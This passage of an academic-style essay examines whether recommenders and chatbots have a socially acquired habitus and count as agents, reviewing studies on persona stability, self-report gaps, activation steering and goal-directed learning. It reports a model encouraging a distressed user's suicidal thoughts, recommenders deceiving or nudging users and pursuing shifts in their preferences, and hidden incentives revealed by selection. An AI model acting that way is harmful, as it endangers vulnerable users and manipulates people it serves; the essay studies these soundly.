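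The definition of habitus in this argument has fewer requirements than Bourdieu's. It doesn't require dispositions to be durable or transposable. Romele and Rodighiero list further features of Bourdieu's concept, including that a habitus shapes what people desire, shows in their bodies, and is passed on by institutions such as families and schools. Leaving these features out makes it easier to show that a model has a habitus, but harder to show that having one is enough for agency, because the people whom sociologists already count as agents have all of them.

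**Durability.** A model can have lasting dispositions even if it is retrained every night. Suppose the music service always trains on the last 90 days of listening, and people's tastes change suddenly. Thirty days later, two thirds of the training data still comes from before the change, so the recommendations will lag behind. This resembles the lag that Bourdieu called hysteresis. Fourcade and Johns mention a real case from the Covid-19 crisis, when stock-management systems went wrong because people's purchases of toilet paper and hand sanitiser were so unlike those in the training data.

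The resemblance is limited. Engineers can choose how long the lag lasts, and it almost disappears if they train on one day's data. Early experience also has the most influence on a habitus, whereas the music service discards all its early data after 90 days. Some of the old tendency may survive because past recommendations influenced what people are playing now. The adaptation to a single user can be even shorter-lived. In the YouTube experiment, about 30 videos were enough to replace it in the sidebar, which is much faster than a person would normally lose a habitus.

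**Transfer to new domains.** Leah's attitude to grand universities carries over to restaurants, but the music recommender can only score music. It can extend what it has learned to new listeners and new combinations of songs, and Fourcade and Johns regard the capacity to go from the known to the unknown as what makes machine learning *learning*. But this kind of extension is like Leah applying her attitude to a second university. For the recommender to do what she does with restaurants, its numbers would have to be useful for something other than music. That could happen if the company used the same list of numbers to recommend books to her, and an experimenter could check whether it does.

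*Tracking Down the Musical Habitus of the Machine* (2025) applies Airoldi's idea to music education. It examines lesson plans from ChatGPT, images from Midjourney and songs from Suno, and asks how such content inherits classifications and dispositions. The study shows that the concept is useful for more than recommenders, but not that dispositions transfer in Bourdieu's sense, because its examples come from three different systems. A single language model that handles many subjects is a better candidate for such transfer, and people have tested chatbots for tendencies that hold across topics.

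Bourdieu often described habitus as something physical. Romele and Rodighiero cite his study of French peasants, in which an old villager recalls that men used to walk with bowed legs and bent arms, as if wielding a scythe. Townspeople recognised a peasant by his walk. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers couldn't acquire the tacit, bodily skills on which human understanding depends. Fourcade and Johns reply that human capacities develop only through interaction, including interaction with machines, so learning doesn't depend decisively on the individual body.

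This reply doesn't settle the question, because a capacity can depend on both interaction and a body. Still, lacking a body doesn't seem to rule out a machine habitus. Habitus is interesting largely because it involves people sorting the world in ways they never chose and can't easily state. A music recommender can reproduce that kind of sorting without a body, but it has at most part of what Bourdieu described, since it can't reproduce Leah's stiffness when she walks into a concert hall.

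**A position and something at stake.** The recommender's lack of stakes is a more serious problem. Bourdieu's agents compete within a field, and Fourcade and Johns compare platforms to fields in which users compete for followers and likes. The musicians on Leah's service have positions in such a field, since they can gain or lose an audience. The company has a position too, because it competes with other services. The recommender affects how all of them do, but it has no position to defend and would lose nothing it had been trying to keep if the company replaced it. A supporter of Airoldi could reply that a system's training objective gives it something to gain. But the objective is a target for adjusting the system's parameters, and it isn't obvious that this target matters to the system.

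It is also unclear whether learning from data is socialisation or merely resembles it. The training procedure alone can't make the learning social, because the same procedure would work on weather records, and nobody would call that socialisation. Airoldi answers that the music service's data bear the imprint of a particular society. That is true, and it justifies calling the model's dispositions *cultural*, but it doesn't yet make the model a member of the culture.

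In Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's account of socialisation, which Fourcade and Johns summarise, children first take on the attitudes of people to whom they have an emotional tie, usually their parents, and later learn the roles that institutions expect them to play. When Leah starts college, she learns what other people expect of her, whereas the recommender that adapts to her learns to predict what she will do. Its designers expect accurate predictions, but they enforce this through the training objective rather than by getting it to recognise a role.

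The second step of the argument therefore holds in a modest form. Trained models do acquire dispositions from records of social life, and some of these dispositions reproduce social divisions that nobody programmed in. Comparing this process to socialisation is useful, but it leaves out the relationships through which a person becomes someone others can hold to a norm. Airoldi recalls in the interview that the idea came to him when he thought that habitus "could be a metaphor" for how these systems work. This is only a casual remark about how a book began, but if "habitus" is a metaphor when applied to machines, what sociologists say about people with a habitus doesn't automatically apply to them.

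### Whether a habitus makes an agent

The step from habitus to agency depends on what "acts" means. If acting requires more than producing outputs that affect people, someone must first show that the recommender acts, which is what most of the dispute is about. If producing such outputs is enough, the premise implies that anything that has socially acquired dispositions and influences people is a social agent.

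A car insurer's pricing formula is a difficult case for this second reading. Suppose the insurer calculates the formula from past claims, and it charges young drivers more. The formula then has a disposition acquired from records of social life. It also affects behaviour, because some young people can't afford to drive, and their absence from the roads changes next year's claims. If a computer applies it automatically, the formula meets every condition that the music recommender meets, though it might contain only six numbers. Airoldi could consistently accept that the formula is a very simple social agent, but then agency in his sense is common and doesn't tell us much. Otherwise he needs a further condition that recommenders satisfy and the formula doesn't. Complexity seems the obvious choice, but he would have to explain how much is enough and why it matters.

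Some sociologists use an even weaker criterion for agency. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) includes recommenders among the "artificial agents" because their outputs elicit human responses, but newest-first feeds and traffic lights also do that. This criterion is harmless for defining what a field will study, but it can't support the claim that learning from society makes recommenders agents, because they would meet it without having learned anything. Romele and Rodighiero note that Bourdieu himself dismissed Latour's equal treatment of humans and non-humans as a "literary game", because he thought that human action has a symbolic dimension that other things lack.

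Airoldi concedes that machines have no consciousness or meaningful understanding. He thinks they can still contribute *practically* to the reproduction of society, as people do in Bourdieu's theory when they act without deliberating. But Leah could at least come to understand what her habits achieve, so the recommender's lack of understanding is different in kind from hers.

Airoldi also concedes that the power over people's digital lives ultimately lies in the "hierarchical culture sedimented within" the code and elsewhere, not in the code itself. According to Rödl, this culture includes the arbitrary goals of platform owners and the prejudices of the people whose behaviour trains the machines. Airoldi can reasonably deny that this concession gives the agency back to people, because Leah's dispositions also came from her surroundings and she is still an agent. The origin of their dispositions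 therefore doesn't settle whether Leah or the recommender is an agent. But sociologists have other grounds for calling Leah an agent, such as her reasons for staying near her brother, while the case for the recommender rests entirely on its inherited dispositions.

Both reviewers ask how much of this is new. Science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other, had treated algorithms as part of social life for years. Cavalcante Silva writes that if the book's whole message were that algorithms are social agents, Airoldi would have come "too late to the party". He also complains that the book uses terms such as "entanglement" and "sociotechnical order" without explaining how they fit together. Rödl warns that specialists may find parts of the book redundant. Airoldi anticipates this criticism in the book, where he says he means to "restate the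 obvious in a sociologically less obvious fashion".

The reviewers still think the book is worthwhile, and its best contribution doesn't depend on whether machines are agents. Research on the culture in algorithms has focused on bias. Airoldi points out in the interview that sociologists who studied only people's prejudices would miss most of what culture does. Leah's music service could be accurate and treat every musician fairly, and still shape a generation of listeners' sense of which kinds of music belong together. A sociologist would need to know whose listening produced the numbers and how listeners' tastes changed afterwards to find out whether it does.

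## Whether chatbots show stable tendencies

A chatbot handles many subjects with one set of parameters, so it is a better place than Leah's music service to look for transposable dispositions. Its behavior is also harder to interpret, because it can use the same parameters to produce text in the voice of a hairdresser, a professor or a pirate.

This versatility comes from the way companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text by very different people, so it learns to write like many of them. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* argues that such a model has absorbed a mixture of value profiles rather than one coherent perspective. In post-training, companies use example conversations and people's ratings of answers to train the model to answer by default as a single character, a helpful assistant.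 A prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, can replace that character with another.

Suppose a chatbot plays a hairdresser who says she dislikes opera. The prompt may have specified this, the model may associate hairdressers with disliking opera, or it may give most of its characters that dislike. A researcher can distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table shows invented results for two models, given as the share of runs in which the character claims to like opera.

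| | Playing a hairdresser | Playing a professor |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 10% | 60% |
| **Model B** | 30% | 80% |

Replacing model A with model B raises the figure by 20 points for every character, so model B has a tendency, relative to model A, to portray characters as liking opera. If the prompt said that the hairdresser sang in an opera chorus, her figure might rise to 95 per cent, and that increase would come from the prompt.

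Replacing the hairdresser with the professor adds 50 points with either model. The liking for opera is part of the professor's character and disappears when the model plays somebody else. But the models themselves are disposed to give professors that taste, and they keep this disposition even while playing a hairdresser or writing computer code, so a chatbot can be disposed to give a character a taste that it doesn't have itself.

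### Occupation and taste in three chatbots

In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) report 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion chatbot Replika. They asked the chatbots to play highly skilled professionals, blue-collar workers, humanities professors, construction workers, computer scientists and hairdressers. The chatbots gave these characters lifestyles and tastes that varied systematically with class. Rama and Airoldi interpret this pattern as a habitus that shows in the models' outputs, though they add that product design partly shapes it.

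The study is evidence that chatbots, like the two models in the table, have learned to associate tastes with classes. It is weaker evidence about differences between the chatbots, because there were only 39 interviews, or about two for each pairing of chatbot and occupation. Since every interviewee was a chatbot, the interviews alone can't show whether real hairdressers and professors differ in the same ways.

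### Simulated answers to a music survey

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, compared characters played by chatbots with real people. They used a 2012 American survey in which 9,249 people said whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. For each person, they wrote a prompt giving the age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home, and asked three models the same questions. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times per person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents.

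All three models simulated respondents who liked more genres than real respondents did. Real respondents liked 24 per cent of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked 40 per cent (Claude) or 46 per cent (GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek). The gap was especially large for folk music, which 19 per cent of real respondents liked, compared with 82 per cent of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

The relations between tastes were also wrong. Ma and colleagues measured these with Cramér's V, which for two yes-or-no questions is

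$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents and $\chi^2$ grows as the answers depart from what two unrelated tastes would produce. V is 0 if knowing that someone likes one genre reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if it settles the matter. Its average over all 136 pairs of genres was about the same in the simulations (0.25) as among real people (0.26), but the models linked the wrong pairs. The correlation between the simulated and real values was only 0.06. Blues and classic rock fell from 0.40 to 0.04, for example, and hip-hop and bluegrass rose from 0.07 to 0.61.

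V has no sign, so it doesn't show whether people who like one genre tend to like or reject the other. For hip-hop and bluegrass, the shares of fans do show this. About 67 per cent of the simulated respondents liked bluegrass and 20 per cent liked hip-hop, so V could reach only about 0.36 if every hip-hop fan also liked bluegrass. The simulated V was higher than that, which means fans of one genre must have tended to reject the other. Among real Americans, the two tastes were almost unrelated.

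Race probably explains much of this. With other characteristics held constant, real white respondents were 12 percentage points more likely than others to like bluegrass and 11 points less likely to like hip-hop. In the simulations, the gaps were about 50 and 43 points. The models also exaggerated gender differences for some genres. Women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals in the survey and 56 points more likely in the simulations. Income predicted a liking for classical music among the simulated respondents but barely did among the real ones. Ma and colleagues associate the simulated pattern with the middle of the twentieth century.

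Ma and colleagues found that the models simulated poorer, less educated and non-white respondents more accurately than richer, more educated and white ones, although they simulated women less accurately than men. The first three results are evidence against an obvious explanation for the models' errors, that the training text contains too little by people outside the educated and affluent majority. That shortage should have made the models least accurate for those three groups.

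### Whether the errors refute a machine habitus

These results are a good reason not to replace survey respondents with chatbots, but a machine habitus doesn't have to be accurate. Leah's picture of the famous university may be quite wrong and still guide what she does. Models from three companies made many of the same errors across thousands of characters, which is what we would expect if they had acquired a lasting way of sorting people and music. Ma and colleagues suggest treating the results as a picture of a counterfactual world that is worth studying even though it doesn't match the real one.

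They offer two conjectures about where the models' picture of people's tastes comes from. The first is that post-training rewards agreeable answers, which may make the models say yes too readily. This can't be the whole explanation, because all three models slightly underestimate the popularity of reggae and Latin music. The second is that the internet contains a lot of talk about culture but few records of what representative samples of people enjoy. A model trained on it would learn that opera is considered elite without learning who listens to it.

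If the second conjecture is right, a chatbot's dispositions would be unlike those of any human group, because they would come more from what people say about taste than from anyone's taste. Post-training also influences these dispositions. *Autocompleting inequality* describes how developers use human judgement in post-training to reshape the inequalities that models reproduce, and argues that commercial imperatives are among the values that matter most.

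"Habitus" still seems too strong a word for the result, because Bourdieu's agents have their own tastes as well as ways of classifying other people. The simulations show only the classifying, and a person who did only that would seem to have a stock of stereotypes. This is not limited to music. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* reports that seven models playing 277 professional philosophers gave less varied answers than the philosophers did.

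The concept could also become impossible to test. If accurate portraits of class are taken as evidence that a model has a human habitus, and inaccurate ones as evidence that it has a machine habitus, no survey result could count against the idea. Its supporters could avoid this by saying in advance which tendencies should persist when the questions or tasks change. Ma and colleagues asked one set of questions in one format, so their data can't show how much would persist.

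### Repeated choices and cultural tests

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, tested whether models make the same choices when they repeat a task. They gave six models a list of 200 story elements, covering events, style, characters and settings, and told them to pick the 20 most useful for planning one story. Each run used a new conversation and a reshuffled list. The researchers varied the instructions, which were basic, focused on quality or focused on creativity, and ran each combination of model and instruction 160 times. They scored the overlap between two runs, with sets of choices $A$ and $B$, as

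$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of shared choices divided by the number of different elements chosen in all.

GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.32 with the quality instruction, or about 10 shared choices out of 20. Choosing at random would give about 2. Qwen-Max stayed below 0.09 with every instruction, or about 3 shared choices, so it had only a weak tendency to repeat its choices. The averages for o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in between.

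Jung and colleagues conclude that the differences between models are typically larger than the differences between instructions. GPT-4.1 is an important exception. It was less consistent than Claude Opus 4 with the basic instruction (0.13 against 0.19) but more consistent with the creativity instruction (0.25 against 0.22), so which of the two is the more predictable storyteller depends on the instruction.

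Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found less stability when they changed the task. They compared American and Chinese systems, in English and in Chinese, on eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, with 100 runs of each combination. In one task, the model chooses which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians are more likely than Americans to pair the seagull with the sky, because the two are related, while Americans tend to pair the two animals. The models showed the opposite pattern, with the American GPT-4o making more relational pairings than the Chinese ERNIE 4.5, and ERNIE making more of them in English than in Chinese. But when the models explained why an employee kept arriving late, Chinese prompts shifted their answers in the direction that studies of people would predict.

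Hu and colleagues call these patterns "machine culture", meaning regularities in output, not beliefs or values. The patterns recur over many runs, but a model's result on one task doesn't reliably predict its result on the next. Part of the evidence for this inconsistency across tasks is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues compare text with images made by separate models, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0. A mismatch between the text and the images therefore doesn't show that any single model is inconsistent.

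When asked in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. This was the most stable answer in the study, but also the least informative. Hu and colleagues attribute this consistently positive "service persona" to post-training, though they didn't test a version of the model without post-training.

### What chatbots report about themselves and what they do

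*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small open models with their post-trained versions. Both sets answered questionnaires on self-regulation and on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers varied the system prompt and the amount of randomness in the answers, and repeated every condition. Post-training reduced the variability of the answers by 40 per cent for the Big Five and 45 per cent for self-regulation.

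Han and colleagues then checked whether the answers predicted behaviour in 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another tested whether a model abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

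Human personality traits may be the wrong categories for chatbots. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, and the models' scores on these traits hardly changed between runs. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to everyday requests.

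On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 with the ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models even this could be due to chance. Human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, with a correlation of 0.63, so the models probably do differ in caution. But the models' descriptions of their own caution correlated −0.14 with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded than average.

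A model can have a stable disposition to describe itself as careful and a quite different disposition when someone asks it for help. Questionnaires measure how the model describes itself, so researchers need to observe what it does to learn how it handles requests for help.

### Characters in a model's internal activity

Researchers who have access to a model's parameters can also look inside it. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) looks for personality traits in them by fitting the equation

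$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

where $s$ is a character's score on a trait such as extraversion, $a$ is the average of the activations for characters with that score, and $b$ is a constant. The fitted list of numbers $w$ is a *direction* for the trait. A researcher can read the trait by checking how far new activations lie along the direction, or try to change it by adding a multiple of $w$ while the model is writing.

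According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), directions in a model's activations have worked well for detecting Big Five traits but less well for changing them. Detecting a trait in the activations therefore doesn't show that it controls what the model writes. The directions also overlap: *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.68 between those for extraversion and openness, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Forcing the directions apart made them much less effective, so the traits may not be separate parts of the model that engineers can adjust one by one.

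Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, asked each role the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. The main axis of difference between roles was almost the same in all three models. The default assistant was very close to one end, along with evaluators and consultants, while ghosts and bards were towards the other. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity, which is evidence that position on this axis affects behaviour.

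A version of Gemma without post-training had nearly the same map. The range of characters therefore seems to come mostly from the text used in pretraining, while post-training steers the model towards one region of the map. This gives the distinction between model and character a physical counterpart, since the map is a lasting property of the model and the character is the model's current position on it.

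### What a tendency must survive

A tendency is worth attributing to something beyond the prompt only if it persists when the prompt is reworded. Contreras also tested the same tendencies with short scenarios in which the model had to choose what it would do. The models' ranking on these scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (a correlation of −0.07). A model can thus give almost identical answers 30 times and still appear to have different tendencies when the format changes.

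Changing a model's role helps separate its own tendencies from those of the character it plays. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' questionnaire answers became much more agreeable, but their readiness to give in to users hardly changed. The self-description depended on the character, while the readiness to give in may belong to the model, unless the instruction was too weak to affect it. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 plan stories as an optimistic writer and as a pessimistic one. It was about equally repetitive in both roles but chose different elements, so its repetitiveness was a better candidate for a disposition of the model than its choice of elements.

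Even the default character may not last through a long conversation. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to the assistant character, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own workings drew them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range prevented this. In Kasirzadeh and McGeer's terms, the assistant's concern for users may be a strong disposition but is not robust. The drift is also a disposition of the model, because it is how the model's parameters respond to that kind of conversation.

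An upgrade normally changes a model's parameters, so a tendency that disappears with it could still have belonged to the old model. But people usually make claims about "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and such a claim holds only if the tendency continues from one version to the next. Hu and colleagues didn't compare versions. Jung and colleagues included two generations of OpenAI's models, and with the basic instruction the overlap between runs was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for GPT-5. They ran GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, a setting they didn't use for GPT-4.1, so the upgrade may not account for the whole difference. To find out which tendencies last across versions, researchers would have to repeat the same prompts, roles and long conversations, with the same settings, on every release.

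## Whether a recommender pursues goals

A tendency can be stable without serving a goal. Glass reliably breaks when hit hard enough, but not in order to achieve anything. Recommenders are a harder case because engineers train them to score well on some measure, such as clicks, and what a recommender shows affects its score. If a recommender favours quarrels, it may do so because of what quarrels lead users to do next, or it may only be repeating a pattern in old data.

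### A reward that depends on the user

X's recommender fits Burr and colleagues' definition of an intelligent software agent, which is an agent in the computing sense. Its environment includes Marta, and it can't click on the posts it shows her, so it does well only if she acts.

Burr and colleagues also describe the user as an agent with her own utilities, and ask how far these agree with the recommender's. If the user wants to be informed and the recommender's utility rises with every click, a good article serves both, while a misleading headline serves only the recommender. Engineers often treat "maximising relevance for the user" and "maximising clicks" as the same goal, but they can't tell from a click why the user clicked. Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways a recommender can get the response that raises its utility.

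| Type of influence | What it does to the user's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercion** | Removes options or attaches conditions to them | Marta can't skip a promotional video |
| **Deception** | Gives her a false idea of what an option offers | A headline promises something that the article doesn't contain |
| **Trading** | Offers her options that serve her goals as well as the recommender's | A news site finds articles she values and gets clicks in return |
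| **Nudging** | Works on her biases and mental shortcuts | An app uses social pressure to get her to share a post |

The boundaries are not always clear. In a German antitrust case, regulators considered whether Facebook was using people's fear of social isolation to extort their agreement to its data terms, or whether they were free to refuse. Nudging can also help the user, as when a fitness device gets someone to do the exercise she had meant to do.

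All four types leave the user's beliefs and wants roughly unchanged, but over a longer period a recommender can also change them. Marta might start to think that most people hold a view because her feed keeps showing it, or she might come to want more of what it shows, which is a preference shift.

These categories describe effects on people, and a system can have such effects without calculating them. A ranking model may put a misleading headline first only because people clicked on similar headlines before. Burr and colleagues note that a design process can find an effective rule of thumb by accident. Their framework therefore describes a recommender's influence well, but it doesn't establish whether the system has that influence as a goal or can only be described as if it did.

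### Why Butlin counts only some learners as agents

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the difference in how a system learns. He is concerned with minimal agency, the least demanding kind of agency, which requires neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a system's behaviour is an action if it meets three conditions:

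1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because pecking gets it food. Its pecking is now an action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with temperature, but it doesn't learn to switch on the heating, so it fails the second condition.

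Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it presumably correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Performing a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also performs a function and isn't one. X's ranking model would presumably meet the conditions in the same way if some pattern inside it correlates with quarrels and training has connected that pattern to a high predicted chance of a reply.

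According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. During training it gets the correct label for each picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the output affects the next input, so the system can learn to accept a small reward now to get a larger one later. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if its behaviour comes from a learning process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that works to improve results over a whole episode of interaction.

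By this standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts isn't an agent, because its predictions don't change the texts. It still isn't an agent when people use it to write, although each word it produces then becomes part of its next input. But if a company rewards a chatbot for how whole conversations turn out, the chatbot could learn to give one reply to set up the next.

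### Two posts for Marta

A small example shows what this kind of learning can do. Suppose a feed shows Marta one post on each of two visits. She clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5. She clicks on her first outrage post with probability 0.4 and on a second with probability 0.9.

| First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Calm | Outrage | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
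| Outrage | Calm | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Outrage | Outrage | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

A *next-click ranker* shows whichever post is more likely to be clicked now. It shows a calm post on both visits, because a calm post has a 0.5 chance of a click and an outrage post has a 0.4 chance. A *total-clicks ranker* maximises expected clicks over both visits, so it shows outrage posts both times. This loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first visit but gains 0.4 on the second.

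The total-clicks ranker could learn this by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The system keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the system has already learned that a second outrage post is worth 0.9 clicks. Each time it opens with outrage, it earns 0.4 on average and arrives in a situation worth 0.9, so its estimate for opening with outrage moves towards 1.3. The estimate for opening with a calm post moves towards 1.0.

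The system can learn this without any concept of Marta's tastes, as long as it has a record of whether she has seen an outrage post and its rewards depend on whether she has.

Opening with outrage is worth $0.4 + 0.9\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and opening with calm is worth $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$. Outrage is therefore worth more only if $\gamma$ is above 0.25. If the engineers set $\gamma$ below that, the system would choose exactly what the next-click ranker chooses, even though it learns by reinforcement.

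On Butlin's account, the total-clicks ranker is an agent and the next-click ranker apparently isn't. He says bandit algorithms are not generally agents either, because in the problems they solve, their choices don't change the situation. But it isn't obvious that pursuing a goal takes two steps. Someone who swats a mosquito does it for one immediate effect. Similarly, a click is an effect of showing a post, so a system that learned to show calm posts because they get clicks seems to be using a means to an end. Butlin could reply that this person can also plan ahead, but that doesn't explain why planning ahead should be necessary for pursuing a goal.

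### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it selects its actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. This definition doesn't require more than one step. A firm that sets the price that earns it the most would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so the rock isn't an agent.

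The main illustration is a mouse on an icy floor with cheese to one side. The mouse chooses left or right, reaches that side with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If someone changed the ice so that the mouse slipped three times out of four, a mouse that had learned about the change would go left. This is evidence that it had been going right *because* that led to cheese.

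The same test works on the two rankers. To remove the preference shift, suppose that Marta's chance of clicking on outrage stays at 0.4 however much of it she sees. Two outrage posts now bring 0.8 expected clicks, and two calm posts still bring 1.0. When retrained under this assumption, the total-clicks ranker returns to calm posts, so it had been showing outrage because of the preference shift. The next-click ranker shows calm posts with or without the shift, so any change its posts make to Marta's tastes is a side effect.

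The next-click ranker may still have immediate clicks as a goal. If Marta's chance of clicking on calm posts fell to 0.3, retraining would make it switch to outrage posts. It is therefore an agent under the short version of the definition, and it pursues immediate clicks but not changes in her tastes.

The full procedure of Kenton and colleagues is stricter, because it requires an agent to stop adapting its decisions once they have no effect. Suppose a fault makes the app show calm and outrage posts at random, whatever the ranker selects, and Marta's chance of clicking on calm posts then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, below her chance of clicking on outrage. A supervised model trained on what she saw and clicked would lower its prediction for calm posts and begin to select outrage, even though its selections have no effect. A system rewarded for the clicks that follow its own selections would get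 0.35 clicks on average whichever kind it selected, so it would have nothing to adapt to. By this test, a next-click ranker that learned from reward is an agent, and one that learned by supervised prediction, as X's documentation describes, isn't.

This result depends on treating what the ranker selects and what the app displays as separate variables. In a simpler model, with only the selection and the click, making the selection ineffective would mean both kinds of post got clicks at the same rate. The supervised model would then have nothing to adapt to either, so it would pass. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. Engineers can measure and change the display separately, which is a good reason to include it here. But two careful people could still describe the same recommender at different levels of detail and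 disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Whether the model adapts or the training does

Both rankers changed their behaviour only when engineers retrained them. If the total-clicks ranker's parameters stayed fixed after the preference shift disappeared, it would keep showing outrage and get 0.8 clicks instead of 1.0. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. They likewise count a thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different one.

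Butlin considers a trained system an agent even if it can no longer learn, because its present outputs result from learning that was sensitive to their consequences. He also thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

His view has an odd consequence, which he accepts. Suppose engineers record every choice of the total-clicks ranker and use supervised learning to train a second model to imitate it. The two models would show Marta the same posts in every situation, but only the original would be an agent. This difference doesn't matter for predicting what Marta will see tomorrow, but it matters more if the world changes. After the preference shift disappears, retraining the original on new rewards would return it to calm posts, while retraining the imitation on the old record would keep it showing outrage.

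They differ, then, in how each gets its next set of parameters, which is a fact about the training. This supports Kenton and colleagues' view of what does the adapting. A fixed total-clicks ranker has a disposition to show outrage, which it got from a goal-directed process. People also have habits that outlast their purpose, such as driving towards an old workplace, but they can notice the mistake and stop.

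Some fixed models can do something similar. Suppose engineers trained a ranker on many users, including some who came to like outrage and some who never did. It might learn to try a few outrage posts on each new user and return to calm ones if the user ignored them. Its parameters would stay the same, yet it would adapt to how its posts affected each user. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a model is much more plausibly an agent in its own right.

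### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Training a recommender only on immediate clicks may not prevent it from pursuing shifts in users' preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses simulations to show why. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. A recommender could cause one by changing what its users like, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict.

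They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. The next-click ranker would get more clicks over two visits if it showed outrage, so the incentive is present, but it is not revealed because the ranker's way of learning would not lead it to that behaviour.

One test is a game that a learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating loses it 0.5 points now and gains it 1 point in the next round. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 points a round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round's points, which makes defecting the better choice every time. Learners that used a standard reinforcement learning method without added selection did defect.

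The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often began to cooperate. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round was receiving the benefit when the learners were compared, so it was more likely to be copied. Even without this selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating in three of five runs, because the learner usually repeated its last choice and so associated cooperation with the good results of earlier cooperation.

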